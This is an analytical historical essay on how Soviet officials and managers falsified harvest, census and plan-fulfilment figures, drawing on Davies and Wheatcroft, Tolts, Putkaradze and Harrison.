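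Officials below Stalin learned to describe hunger in terms he would accept. Davies and Wheatcroft cite two reports, both dated 28 February 1933. The Ukrainian party apparatus wrote that most of the starving were lazy people who disrupted the collective farms. The executive committee of Ukraine's Dnepropetrovsk region reported that the secret police had checked a number of villages and found that many of the hungry were active farmers who had worked well above the average number of days. The region's party leader, Mendel Khataevich, confirmed this in March. The hierarchy therefore received both the facts and a more convenient version that blamed the victims.

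Stalin knew far more about the famine under his rule than Mao can be shown to have known about his. Party officials such as Roman Terekhov warned him, and the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him that peasants were eating dogs and cats. The officials who managed the state's grain also repeatedly wrote to him with their concerns. In December 1932 they planned to have 3.6 million tonnes in store by the following July, but by May they expected less than 1.4 million. In April 1933 the deputy premier Valerian Kuibyshev reported that he was using a surplus in the reserves to keep up supplies. Stalin wrote "Why?" in the margin and ordered cuts in the number of people receiving rations.

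The stocks turned out larger than these officials had forecast. On 4 July they told Stalin they had 1.39 million tonnes, but a plan approved a month later listed 1.83 million for the same date, and the published figure is 2 million. Davies and Wheatcroft found no explanation. Late deliveries or poor bookkeeping might explain the difference. Stalin was always demanding bigger reserves, so it is also possible that the officials hid some grain from him, much as factory managers hid spare capacity.

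Unlike China's leaders in 1959, the Soviet government also cut grain exports. They fell from 4.7 million tonnes in the year after the 1931 harvest to 1.6 million in the next. The 1.6 million tonnes would still have fed eight million people for a year at 200 kilograms each. In the first half of 1933, during the worst months of the famine, the state exported only about 220,000 tonnes.

Davies and Wheatcroft conclude that Stalin was fully informed about the scale of the famine. Tauger writes that the leadership did not fully understand the crisis and so responded inconsistently. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Stalin could have known that millions were starving and still have overestimated how much grain there was. That mistake would have made it easier for him to believe that the peasants had caused their own hunger.

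### Counting grain before it reached the barn

From 1933 the government measured the harvest in a way that inflated the figure. The method grew out of an older distrust of peasants. *Measuring Russian and Soviet Agricultural production in the 19th and 20th centuries* (Wheatcroft, 2010) describes how statisticians in the 1920s assumed that peasants understated their crops and so adjusted the figures upward. The size of the correction was a matter of judgement, and control over it passed to a council of "experts" on which planners and procurement officials could in effect vote for the harvest figure that suited them. The statistical office lost its independence in late 1929, when the government merged it into Gosplan.

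In early 1932 the economist V. V. Osinskii took charge of a reformed statistical office and tried to make the estimates more objective. His staff introduced the *metrovka*, in which inspectors cut and weighed the grain on sample plots of one square metre. This gave the "biological yield", the crop standing in the field. Osinskii's office meant to subtract the losses from reaping, carting and threshing to arrive at the "barn yield", the grain that people could eat. During the famine the government treated the two yields as the same, so its total overstated the grain available even though the sampling method was sound.

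A decree of 17 December 1932 set up commissions to do this across the country, and their estimates fed into procurement quotas. Tauger writes in *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933* that until 1939 the rules allowed a deduction of at most 10 percent for losses, although real losses averaged at least 25 percent. The table shows the effect on an imaginary farm with 1,000 hectares of grain, a standing crop of 880 kilograms per hectare (the official average for 1933), losses of a quarter and an assumed levy of 30 percent.

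| Tonnes of grain | With the 10 percent deduction | With no deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Standing crop | 880 | 880 |
| Official harvest | 792 | 880 |
| Grain in the barn | 660 | 660 |
| Levy at 30 percent of the official harvest | 238 | 264 |
| Levy as share of grain in the barn | 36% | 40% |
| Left on the farm | 422 | 396 |

The official harvest is a fifth too high with the deduction and a third too high without it, even if nobody on the farm lies. The chairman may come under suspicion because he has 660 tonnes where the commission found 792, and the difference looks like theft or waste.

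The national biological harvest of 1933 was 89.9 million tonnes, and the barn harvest was 68.5 million. The larger figure overstated the grain available to eat and made a recovery look like a triumph. Planners who knew the method could roughly correct for it, unlike China's planners in 1958, who faced a different rate of exaggeration in every province. Foreigners also corrected the figures. Wheatcroft (1981) notes that the leading Western experts on Soviet farming refused to believe the sharp rise in output after 1933.

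Osinskii hoped that a separate network of inspectors would be safe from pressure by local officials, who wanted low estimates to keep their quotas down. But the inspectors also came under pressure to give high ones. In July 1933 Stalin and Molotov announced that "statistical wrecking" was taking place, and an inspector who reported a small crop could now be charged with sabotage. After a dispute over the 1936 harvest, the government abolished Osinskii's harvest committee and accused him of wrecking too.

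*Soviet Statistics under Stalinism* (Wheatcroft, 2019) reports that the exaggeration grew with time. In October 1952 Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's chief lieutenants, told a party congress that the year's harvest was 8 billion puds, or 131 million tonnes, and that the Soviet Union had solved its grain problem for good. Six years later Nikita Khrushchev, who had abandoned the biological yield, admitted that farms had brought in only 5.6 billion puds, or 92 million tonnes, in 1952. Malenkov's figure was 43 percent too high. Losing a quarter of the crop in the field would explain an excess of only 33 percent, so either the losses were greater or the inspectors had also overestimated the standing crop.

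After Stalin's death, statisticians revised the harvest estimates from 1933 onwards but left the inflated estimate for 1932 unchanged. The "corrected" Soviet series therefore puts the famine harvest of 1932 at 69.9 million tonnes, more than the 68.5 million it gives for the 1933 harvest that ended the famine. Davies and Wheatcroft estimate 56 million tonnes for 1932 and 65 million for 1933.

### The census of 1937

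Population figures caused Stalin more trouble than harvest figures because a census would eventually expose a false one. Statisticians estimated the population at 160.5 million at the beginning of 1934, fewer than a year before, but Stalin announced 168 million in a speech. The printed version lowered that figure by a million. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) cites the memoirs of Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical office. According to Kurman, when the head of the office raised the matter, Stalin replied that he himself knew which figure to give. In December 1935, Stalin added that the population was growing by about three million a year. Together, his two claims imply a population of some 177 million by January 1937.

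Registered births and deaths suggested a lower total. The December 1926 census had counted 147 million people, and adding the births registered since then and subtracting the deaths gave about 168 million. Either total gave the leadership reason to expect a large increase, and Soviet newspapers had been celebrating one for years.

From September 1935 a commission under Molotov settled the questions for the 1937 census and, according to Statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War*, removed many that might have exposed serious problems. A question on religion remained and set off rumours, and nearly 200 people in a district of Belorussia refused to answer anything. Census-takers counted the population on a single day, 6 January 1937, except in remote areas, which had later dates or other arrangements. The army and the secret police counted their own people, and special teams counted travellers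 on trains and in railway stations so that none would be missed or counted twice.

The census counted 162,003,225 people. Ivan Kraval', who now ran the statistical office, reported the number to Stalin and Molotov on 11 February in a document translated as *1937*. He did not alter the total, but he tried to make it acceptable. He wrote that the population had grown by 1 percent a year, faster than in England, Germany, France or the United States, and that the number of people living in towns had doubled. He blamed the gap between the expected and actual totals on badly run registration offices. He then listed farming regions with "unfavourable indices of population movement" and said rich peasants had resisted collectivisation most fiercely there. In the Dnepropetrovsk region, the rural population had fallen by 26.3 percent. The published extracts from his report do not mention hunger.

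Kraval' was partly right about the registration offices, whose failures help explain the missing millions. Kurman put the gap between the registered population increase and the census at 6.3 million people. Davies and Wheatcroft assign about 1.4 million of these to the famine in Kazakhstan and 0.3 million to deaths in camps and places of exile. They guess that the offices failed to record another 3.6 million deaths over the decade, mostly of infants and of people in the non-European republics. That leaves 1.1 million unregistered famine deaths elsewhere. Adding these and the 2.9 million registered famine deaths to those in Kazakhstan, the camps and exile gives their total of 5.7 million. Using the same census, which Stalin suppressed, three Russian demographers attributed nearly all the missing people to 1932–33 and arrived at 8.5 million.

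Later research has found little wrong with the 1937 census. The modern corrections that Tolts compares in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* raise the total by only 0.4 to 0.5 percent, and he suspects that even these are too large. But in September 1937 the government announced in *Pravda* that the census had involved "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to *The Lost Census* on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. The government classified the results. A firing squad shot Kraval' that month. The authorities executed three successive heads of the statistical office during the terror of 1937–39, including Osinskii, and arrested many of their staff.

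Kraval' and his colleagues are an exception to the rule that frightened subordinates report what the ruler wants. They probably did not foresee how harshly Stalin would react, and a census involving hundreds of thousands of counters is difficult to falsify in a few weeks. They may also have believed in doing the job properly. Stalin cannot have been much surprised by their result, because the estimate he had overridden in 1934 was within two million of it.

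### How the 1939 census reached 170 million

The government held another census on 17 January 1939. On 10 February the new head of statistics, Ivan Sautin, reported a preliminary total of 167.3 million to Stalin and Molotov. A month later Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet Union had 170 million inhabitants. The final official result was 170.6 million.

Tolts describes how the statisticians raised the total to 170.6 million from the roughly 167.6 million people actually counted. Census-takers had also filled in "control forms" for people who might have been missed, such as travellers away from home, and the statisticians added many of these to the total, probably often without good reason. They then increased the result by 1 percent to allow for people whom both procedures had supposedly overlooked. The 1 percent increase therefore accounts for about 1.7 million of the added people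 and the control forms for the other 1.3 million.

Even 167.6 million may be slightly too high. Census-takers had to count everyone who had slept in a building, as well as residents who had spent the night elsewhere in the same town. A woman staying with her sister across town could therefore be counted at both addresses. The rules for the 1959 census prevented this double counting.

The office also took the census forms of 758,743 prisoners in Russian labour camps and added about half to the count for Ukraine and half to that for Kazakhstan, the two republics that had lost the most people to famine. The transfers made up 1.2 percent of Ukraine's official population and 6.1 percent of Kazakhstan's, including almost one in ten men there. They disguised the famine losses and hid how many prisoners lived around the camps.

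These adjustments deceived outsiders for a long time. Moscow published the result in 1939, during talks with Britain and France about an alliance. Time magazine saw it as an answer to foreign suspicions about Soviet strength, which the suppressed census had aroused. In 1951 an émigré who had run a regional statistical office under Stalin described how officials had used the control forms to inflate the count. Another émigré replied that falsifying a census was so complicated and risky that even Soviet statisticians would not have tried. Most specialists agreed with him until the archives opened.

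The 1939 census total is about 1.8 percent above the real count, compared with 31 percent for the biological harvest of 1933. Wheatcroft regards the census results as fairly realistic, and the historian Robert Conquest was too harsh in calling the census "totally worthless". The falsification was small because Stalin needed only a few million extra people by then. The true population in January 1939 was still below the 168 million he had claimed five years before.

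### Putkaradze's model of accumulating lies

The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze has tried to describe such distortions with equations. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, imagines a ruler who has a plan and learns from advisers how far the country has strayed from it:

*dv* = α(−*v* + *e*) *dt* + σ *dW*

*de* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*) *dt*

Here *v* is the real gap between the country's output and the plan, and *e* is the part of that gap the advisers conceal. A shortfall makes both negative. The ruler sees only *v* − *e* and corrects that visible gap at speed α. The term σ *dW* stands for random shocks such as bad weather. The concealment grows at a rate that depends on *k* and on *g*, a function that is never negative, so the concealment never shrinks.

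Suppose the harvest is 10 million tonnes below plan and α is 0.5 per month. A ruler with honest advisers sees the whole shortfall and starts to close it at 5 million tonnes a month. If his advisers hide 9 million tonnes, he sees a shortfall of 1 million and starts to close it at only 0.5 million a month. In the long run the advisers hide nearly all of the shortfall, which keeps growing while the ruler still sees a small, manageable one. Adding more advisers does not help if all of them lie a little more each month.

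Putkaradze assumes that advisers cannot scale back their lies, because an adviser who turns honest appears to be reporting a sudden collapse. China's county secretaries had this problem in 1959, but those in Xinyang did cut their projections when superiors questioned them, so the assumption does not always hold. Putkaradze also considers a version of the model in which advisers can retreat from small lies, and finds it more stable. He recommends that rulers let advisers take back false statements without punishment, though he doubts that any real dictator would.

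He tested the model against the gap between the Soviet grain figures for 1928–1940 and the lowest Western estimates. He set α and *k* in advance and fitted two other parameters to the data, one for how cautious advisers become as their lie grows and one that shifts the curve in time. He then chose σ so that the model's random scatter matched the scatter in the data. The curve follows the data reasonably well.

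The fit is weak evidence for the theory. A formula with two adjustable numbers can easily draw a smooth rising line through at most thirteen annual points, and many other explanations would also predict a rise. Putkaradze took the size of the scatter from the data, so its agreement with the data doesn't test the theory. A stricter test would be to fit the early years and predict the later ones.

The uncertainty in the grain estimates is also larger than the variation the model is supposed to explain. For 1932 alone, the gap is between 8 and 20 million tonnes in Davies and Wheatcroft's range, while the random variation in Putkaradze's fit is about 2 million. He admits that figures from autocracies are notoriously unreliable, but using only the lowest Western estimate hides how much the result could change.

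In the equations, *v* is the distance between real output and the ruler's goal. Putkaradze had no separate series for the goal, so he used the official harvest instead. But the difference between the official and real harvests is the size of the lie, labelled *e* in the model. If the model is correct, *v* and *e* become nearly equal in the long run, but substituting one for the other on that basis assumes what the data were meant to show.

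The fitted curve also implies that advisers were already hiding almost 10 million tonnes in 1924, the year Putkaradze gives for Stalin's rise to power. Peasants then farmed their own land, and statisticians were raising the figures because they suspected peasants of understating them. Later, the use of biological yield alone put the announced 1933 harvest 21 million tonnes above the actual one. If the official series includes that jump, the fit counts a change of definition made in Moscow as a gradual increase in advisers' fear. In the model, the ruler always wants an accurate figure and never gets one, whereas Stalin had an accurate population estimate in 1934 and replaced it with his own.

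## False plan reports by Soviet managers, 1943–1962

Every month a Soviet factory director reported how much of his plan he had fulfilled. If the true figure was 99 percent, he had a strong reason to write 100. Russians called the fictitious goods in such reports *pripiski*, or "add-ons". This fraud was a crime because state plans had the force of law. In *Forging Success*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2010) studied it using the files of Soviet courts and party investigators, which outsiders could read only after the archives opened. The files run from 1943 to 1962, so they give some idea of whether managers lied less after Stalin died and failure became less dangerous.

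### The price of one percent

A director who missed his monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in a few cases as much as 200 percent. A director with a salary of 1,000 rubles and a 30 percent bonus earned 1,300 rubles if he reported meeting 100 percent of the plan and 1,000 if he reported 99. The rest of the management team shared in these rewards, so a director who admitted a shortfall also cost his colleagues money. Directors who repeatedly missed the plan faced reprimands, transfers and lasting damage to their careers.

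Lying about output was harder for a Soviet manager than for a Chinese county secretary, because the manager's customers were waiting for the goods. In *Pripiski (plan fraud)*, Harrison (2016) gives the example of a steel mill that has a plan of 100 tons, claims to have made 100 and delivers 70. This leaves the state purchaser 30 tons short, as well as the factories further down the line, which have their own plans to meet. Any of them could expose the mill, so its director needs the purchaser to sign for steel that has not arrived.

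Purchasers often signed for missing goods because they would need the same supplier next month. A supplier could reward a cooperative purchaser by delivering the goods later, or punish a difficult one with even worse deliveries. This worked until the arrears grew large enough to endanger the purchaser's own plan.

Regional party and government officials often joined in the false reporting because, like China's provincial leaders, they could report success only if those below them did. Stalin knew this, and he relied for honest information on a few bodies that specialised in planning, statistics, policing and party discipline. Most of the detailed cases come from the files of one of these bodies, the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members.

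### Two sets of records

On 16 July 1946 the government issued a secret decree that condemned plan fraud as a "criminal, anti-state practice" and criticised prosecutors and courts for tolerating it. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. In the first four months they tried 249 people and convicted 242, most of whom went to prison. Four received death sentences, with Moscow's approval. The justice ministries of the Soviet republics had to report on the campaign, and Harrison's first dataset consists of the 59 trials summarised in their reports. His second consists of 101 investigations of plan fraud that the party control commission carried out between 1943 and 1962. The investigators rejected 13 complaints and upheld 88.

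| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest number in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as share of plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state (rubles) | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |
| Median loss to the state (rubles) | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average distance from Moscow (km) | 1,675 | 807 |

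Many files lack figures. The share of the plan involved is known for only 10 trials and 29 investigations, and the loss for only 29 trials and 46 investigations. A few frauds, the largest worth 16 million rubles, raise the averages far above the medians. Even the median loss in the trials, however, was about three years' pay for an average state employee in 1946.

Neither dataset is a random sample. Russia held 121 of the trials but described only about a quarter of them, probably the more serious or complicated ones. Seven republics sent no reports. In the late 1950s the party commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year on all subjects and investigated about 1,000, chosen by unknown criteria. The figures of 25 and 22 percent therefore describe frauds that somebody noticed and thought worth pursuing, and cannot be used to estimate how much an ordinary factory exaggerated.

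The number of cases is tiny for a country with tens of thousands of farms and factories. Russian courts heard at most about 40 cases a month at the height of the campaign. In 1948, by comparison, Soviet courts sent more than 300,000 people to prison for six years or more under a new law on theft of state property. Soviet émigrés interviewed by Western researchers before the archives opened mostly agreed that small false reports were common and large ones rare. One former ministry official thought serious people didn't falsify reports, because "everyone is checking up all the time".

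Harrison suggests that the authorities recorded perhaps one minor fraud in a thousand. He starts from a review of surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser offences, or 17 lesser offenders for every serious one. If Soviet managers behaved similarly and investigators found a third of the serious frauds, the few minor frauds in the files are about a thousandth of the real number. The calculation shows how much minor fraud could have escaped notice, but it can't establish how common such fraud was, because it relies on the behaviour of modern scientists and a guess about how many serious frauds investigators found.

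### Hidden reserves and late tanks

The safest way to meet a plan dishonestly was to use reserves that the planners did not know about. Managers hid spare machines, materials, workers and even land, and drew on them when supplies failed. The output was real, but the manager lied about what he had used to produce it. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which raised the apparent yield of its declared fields. A textile factory near Vladimir fulfilled its plan with more equipment than it was authorised to have. Only five of the party cases involved hidden reserves. In all five, an insider had exposed a manager who was also guilty of other abuses, such as corruption or nepotism. This suggests that managers who were otherwise careful were usually not caught.

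A second method was to count the following month's output toward the current month's plan. Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Chelyabinsk, reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan. It actually finished the August tanks on 15 September, so 44 percent of the September plan was still unfinished at the end of that month. The provincial party secretary responsible for tanks knew this and told the director to make up the difference by 5 October, which meant doing nearly half a month's work in five days. On 2 October the factory reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of its September plan, which it actually completed on 15 October.

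On 6 October the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director, Moroz, on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. In his earlier draft of *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) adds that the workers were indignant when they heard of the prize, since they knew they hadn't earned it. Moroz then hid the minister's message and the fact that the prize was for September. The workers' complaints probably helped expose the fraud.

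Between 15 September and 15 October the factory built a full month's quota of tanks. It was working at the planned rate but half a month late, and it could have kept reporting success as long as the delay did not grow. The danger was a further setback, such as a shortage of parts or a sudden increase in the buyer's plan.

Harrison wondered whether such frauds explain "storming", a well-known pattern in Soviet industry in which factories idled early in the month and then rushed to finish the plan. A director who counted unfinished goods as output on the last day of the month would also report a sudden burst of production followed by almost none. Managers may have blamed storming on lazy workers to hide their own false reports, but Harrison left the question open.

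### Unfinished flats and missing potatoes

Some managers never expected to make up the shortfall and passed off bad or nonexistent goods as real output. A transport depot reported journeys that its drivers never made. A brick factory near Moscow, run by the interior ministry with forced labour, counted more than a third of a million bricks that nobody had graded.

The largest example Harrison describes is in housing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev's government promised to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years. In the last days of 1960 the leaders of Chelyabinsk accepted as complete 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plaster, water, drainage or heating. Some had no roof. The city had done much the same in 1958 and 1959, and repairs to the housing from those years had cost 27 million rubles. In 1959 the city executive had also illegally cut its construction plan, failed to complete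 even the smaller plan properly, and shared out a million rubles in bonuses. The officials who signed for the buildings, unlike the tenants, did not have to live in them. Residents protested and a newspaper criticised the officials, but the provincial party defended them.

In agriculture, sellers and buyers worked together so that both could report success. One method was the buy-back, in which a farm sold the state produce it did not have and received a certificate that it was storing the goods for later delivery. If it failed to deliver, it had to buy the missing goods back at the retail price.

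In November 1960 western Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of the 607,000 tons of potatoes it owed the industrial east, and the Ukrainian government allowed farms to cover the gap with storage certificates. In the Ovruch district, farms "sold" 2,000 tons to the procurement office at 340 rubles a ton and received 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms paid 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles, for potatoes the office had never received.

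The farms had lost 720,000 rubles and the workers of eastern Ukraine had no potatoes, but the records falsely showed that the farms had met their delivery plan and that the procurement office had bought 2,000 tons and resold them at the proper margin. The office also recorded the farms' penalty payments as retail sales, which falsified the statistics for trade and consumption.

The other method was the carousel, in which the state bought the same real goods twice. In December 1958 officials in the Krasny Kholm district, north of Moscow, saw that they would miss their plan of 38.4 tons of dairy products. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy butter and other dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these to the state as their own. The operation brought in 1.5 tons, about 4 percent of the plan. The farms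 lost money on every kilogram because they bought at the retail price and sold at the lower state price. The purchases also left less butter for families in the towns.

In 1960 the Red Bavaria brewery in Leningrad bought 1.7 million rubles' worth of malt from the Stepan Razin brewery and sold a similar amount back. Each brewery counted its sale as output, and the extra one or two percent took each just past its quarterly target.

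The table shows how often the party commission found each method. A few cases involved more than one.

| Method | Cases | Share in agriculture | Average loss (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | 20% | 343,000 (one case) |
| Borrowing from the next month | 21 | 0% | 1,865,000 |
| Bad or imaginary goods | 15 | 20% | 1,841,000 |
| Buy-backs and carousels | 23 | 96% | 2,316,000 |
| Unclear from the file | 31 | 19% | 334,000 |

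Buy-backs and carousels needed over 12 accomplices on average, far more than the other frauds. In one district of Mordovia in 1960, 39 farm managers, 24 local officials and 13 buying agents knew of a fraud involving hundreds of livestock and almost a million eggs. The schemes also became less safe as they spread, because a district could not buy up its neighbours' butter if the neighbours were trying to do the same.

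Harrison argues that medium-sized conspiracies were the best hidden, because one person could not arrange a consistent story with buyers and superiors, and a large group was likely to include someone who would talk. The idea is sensible, but his data do little to support it. He points to a gap in the trials, where 37 cases had one or two defendants, only six had three to five, and five had more. These add up to only 48 of the 59 trials, and the total of 163 defendants suggests that most of the missing 11 also had three to five, which would remove much of the gap. The party investigations show no obvious gap either, with 34 of 86 cases in that range.

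### Prison for a few, reprimands for most

In the trials of 1946–47, sentences depended heavily on how many people had taken part in the fraud. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the ringleader's. The size of the fraud had a weaker and less consistent effect. The courts may have been protecting the chain of command by punishing conspiracy more reliably than theft, since officials who could agree on a false story could mislead Moscow about almost anything.

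Offenders near Moscow seem to have fared better. Each doubling of the distance from the capital added about seven months to the average sentence. The fifth of the population living closest to Moscow accounted for half the party investigations but fewer than a tenth of the trials. Harrison attributes this to personal connections and to the greater value of managers in the central regions. But part of the contrast must come from which records survived. Russia supplied three-quarters of the trials but only half the summaries, so distant republics such as Uzbekistan are overrepresented in the summaries.

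Outside the campaign, plan fraud rarely led to court. Four-fifths of the party cases ended in nothing worse than a transfer, and the authorities considered prosecution in only one case in seven. The penalty was not measurably related to the size of the fraud. Prosecutors were reluctant too. In 1948 they dropped a case over an illegal bonus of 40,000 rubles because the managers had left the factory. In 1949 three managers at Azovstal, a major steelworks, obtained nearly 130,000 rubles in illegal bonuses. They received party reprimands and promised to repay the money, but were not tried.

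Superiors were this lenient partly because honest managers also broke rules. A director who obtained steel through an illegal exchange might have done it to build tanks for the army or to enrich himself, and his superiors often couldn't tell which. Experienced managers were also scarce, and the Great Terror of 1937–38 had shown the harm done by destroying them. A superior could also keep proof of an offence and use it later to control the offender, which made a compromised subordinate more useful to him than a clean one.

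Harrison adds that a false report could suit the leadership. The honest remedy for an impossible plan was to lower it, but that meant admitting that Moscow had made a mistake. When a manager lied and his superiors accepted the lie, the plan remained officially correct and nobody had to exhaust the workforce trying to fulfil it. This explains why the authorities tolerated individual frauds, though the harm outweighed the benefit if they then used the false result to set the next plan.

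People who reported fraud could expect less protection than those who committed it. Harrison draws here on Nicholas Lampert, who studied Soviet whistle-blowers and found that retaliation was normal. Most whistle-blowers complained to distant authorities about their own bosses, who controlled their jobs and homes. A 1947 law made it a crime not to report the theft of state property, which implies that people were unwilling to inform voluntarily.

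A case at a brick factory near Moscow shows, on a small scale, the risk of reporting fraud. The factory's former commandant, Selivanov, reported a false count of bricks and several cases of petty theft. Investigators confirmed the fraud, and the ministry dismissed the chief engineer. Another party member, Osipov, then accused Selivanov of slandering the factory's leaders. Osipov never explained what the slander was and did not come to his interview, so the commission rejected the charge.

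Some people still wrote to Moscow to report fraud, many of them anonymously. Newcomers had good reason to speak up, because if they stayed silent they would share the blame for frauds that had never benefited them. Others feared that investigators would later decide they "must have known", and some believed in Soviet law. Their letters gave Moscow the kind of information that Beijing did not get from Xinyang in 1959–60, where the post office confiscated appeals for help. But a complainant near the capital was much more likely to get attention than one in Siberia, and the commission usually closed a file as soon as it learned that local officials had already issued a reprimand.

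### The law of equal cheating

Western economists who studied Soviet growth had to judge how much such false reports distorted the national statistics. In 1956 the British economist Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. He reasoned that managers surely exaggerated, but that there was no reason to think they exaggerated more in one year than in another. Reported output would then be too high, but its growth rate would be about right.

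If *c* is fictitious output as a share of real output, the argument is

reported growth = real growth × (1 + *c* this year) / (1 + *c* last year),

where growth means this year's output divided by last year's. Say real output grows by 5 percent a year and managers always add 5 percent. The two exaggerations cancel, and reported growth is also 5 percent. If they add 8 percent in the second year, reported growth jumps to 8 percent. If they return to 5 percent in the third, it falls to about 2 percent. Over a decade, though, a rise in padding from 5 to 8 percent adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

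Nove offered no evidence for the "law of equal cheating". Gregory Grossman complained in 1960 that people accepted it only because it was convenient. Stephen Shenfield later suggested that managers would lie more when their plans were harder to fulfil.

In a simple model that Harrison uses, a manager divides his effort between producing goods and faking them, and each becomes harder the more he does of it. Suppose producing *x* units puts a burden of *x*² on him and faking *y* units a burden of 9*y*². With a plan of 100, his total burden is smallest when he produces 90 and fakes 10, because at that point one more unit of either would add the same burden. If the plan rises to 110, he produces 99 and fakes 11, so the false share remains a tenth, as Nove's law requires. If the plan is 100 and a bad harvest triples the burden of production, he produces only 75 and fakes 25. Raising the burden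 of faking from 9*y*² to 19*y*², perhaps through tougher penalties, would cut the false output in a normal year to 5. These formulas are invented, and with different ones a higher plan could also change the false share.

The party investigations peaked in wartime, in 1952 and in 1960, with almost no cases in between. Harrison treats the peaks as waves of crime, which would refute the idea that managers all cheated equally. His main evidence is that frauds were larger in years with more cases. Each extra case was associated with an average loss about 12 percent higher. A police crackdown should lower the average loss, because it catches small offenders who would normally escape. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about false reporting in agriculture.

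Harrison was less certain in his 2009 draft, where he doubted that changes in offending could be clearly separated from changes in detection. That doubt still applies to the 1960 peak. He dates cases by when the fraud took place, but many of the documents about 1960 come from 1961, after a huge meat fraud in the Ryazan region had become a public scandal. Such a scandal would prompt more complaints about farms, where the largest frauds were, which could raise both the number of cases and their average size. There probably was a real wave of fraud, since buy-backs and carousels do not appear in the wartime files, but its size is uncertain.

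The causes of the waves are also uncertain. The Soviet economy grew more steadily in the 1950s than ever before, so general economic shocks cannot explain the rise in fraud. Harrison thinks managers copied neighbours whose fraud seemed to go unpunished. They may have, but Khrushchev also raised meat targets enormously at the end of the decade, which fits Shenfield's explanation even if managers did not copy each other.

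Harrison concludes that plan fraud probably had little effect on long-term growth rates but may have distorted the rates for particular years. Some of the errors evened out over time. Once tank factory no. 255 was half a month late, for example, its later monthly reports gave about the right amount of output for the wrong dates. Officials were also supposed to remove large frauds from the accounts when investigators uncovered them.

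The frauds in the party files averaged 22 percent of the plan and lasted between seven and eight months, so each inflated a year's reported output by roughly 14 percent of the annual plan. If one enterprise in ten had committed such a fraud every year, reported national output would have been about 1.4 percent too high. One in ten is only a guess, but even at three in ten, the error would have been about 4 percent.

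### Why official growth was still far too high

Soviet growth figures were wrong by much more than that. Officials claimed that national income had multiplied more than eight times between 1928 and 1950 and industrial production more than 11 times. In *Has Soviet Growth Ceased?*, Nove (1990) called the official figures for industrial growth since 1928 incredible, although he accepted that real growth had been impressive. His law was about managers' lies and was not a defence of the official growth figures.

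Much of the exaggeration came from prices. Statisticians valued output in the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" to keep inflation from affecting the totals. Harrison (1999) explains in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* that hidden inflation arose when new products replaced old ones. A product that had not existed in 1926 had no price from that year, so enterprises could enter it at close to its current, inflated price.

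A hypothetical factory makes 1,000 pumps valued at 10 rubles each, for a total of 10,000 rubles. Prices then triple, and the factory switches to a slightly different pump, which it enters at 30 rubles. It still makes 1,000 pumps, but its output in "unchanged" prices has risen to 30,000 rubles. An inspector could not detect the inflated figure by counting pumps, because none would be missing.

The best-known attempt to correct the figures was made by two Soviet writers, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin. In 1987 they argued in the magazine *Novy Mir* that Soviet national income had grown six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1985, while the official figure was more than eightyfold. Khanin relied heavily on physical quantities, such as electricity and materials, which rising prices could not inflate.

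Plan fraud could account for only a small part of this difference. If fraud explained all of it, more than 90 percent of the output reported in 1985 would not have existed, and no network of friendly buyers could have concealed that. Khanin's series mainly corrects for hidden inflation, so the gap between his figures and the official ones does not measure how much Soviet managers lied.

His figures were not always the lowest. For the 1950s he estimated growth of about 7 percent a year, compared with roughly 10 percent in the official statistics and 5 percent in the CIA's. For the late 1970s he estimated about 1 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the official statistics and 2 percent in the CIA's. The CIA used a broader measure of national income, so the comparison is approximate. Harrison warns against assuming that the lowest estimate of Soviet growth must be the most reliable.

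### Bonuses or fear

Managers who lied about their plans rarely claimed much more than the target. In the 16 party cases that record the reported figure, the lowest was exactly 100 percent and the median was 100.9. This restraint, quite unlike the Chinese yield reports of 1958, could reflect either a wish to be safe or greed. A manager earned the fulfilment bonus at 100 percent, and a much higher result would have encouraged the planners to raise his next target.

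The timing of plan fraud is better evidence. The largest wave came in 1960, but if terror had been the main cause, fraud should have declined after 1953, when missing the plan became less dangerous. Lying about results had also become less dangerous, so fear may still have been important under Stalin. The 1960 wave does show, however, that widespread fraud could continue without terror.

Money certainly motivated some managers. The average private gain in the trials was about 80,000 rubles, mostly from illegal bonuses, though a management team might share the sum. Harrison also cites a 2009 survey of more than 2,600 firms around the world. Accounting fraud had affected 6.6 percent of firms that gave senior executives no performance-related pay, and 15.5 percent of those where it made up more than half of executives' pay. This pattern is consistent with large bonuses encouraging false reports,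 though firms that pay this way may differ in other respects.

Bonuses explain the farm frauds less well. The files record no private gain from any of the 23 buy-backs and carousels, and the farms lost money on them. The organisers were protecting their own reputations and careers and those of the local party leaders who had brought them together. Harrison also found managers who falsified reports to hide embezzlement, and others whose factories were so badly run that they could not have produced an honest report.

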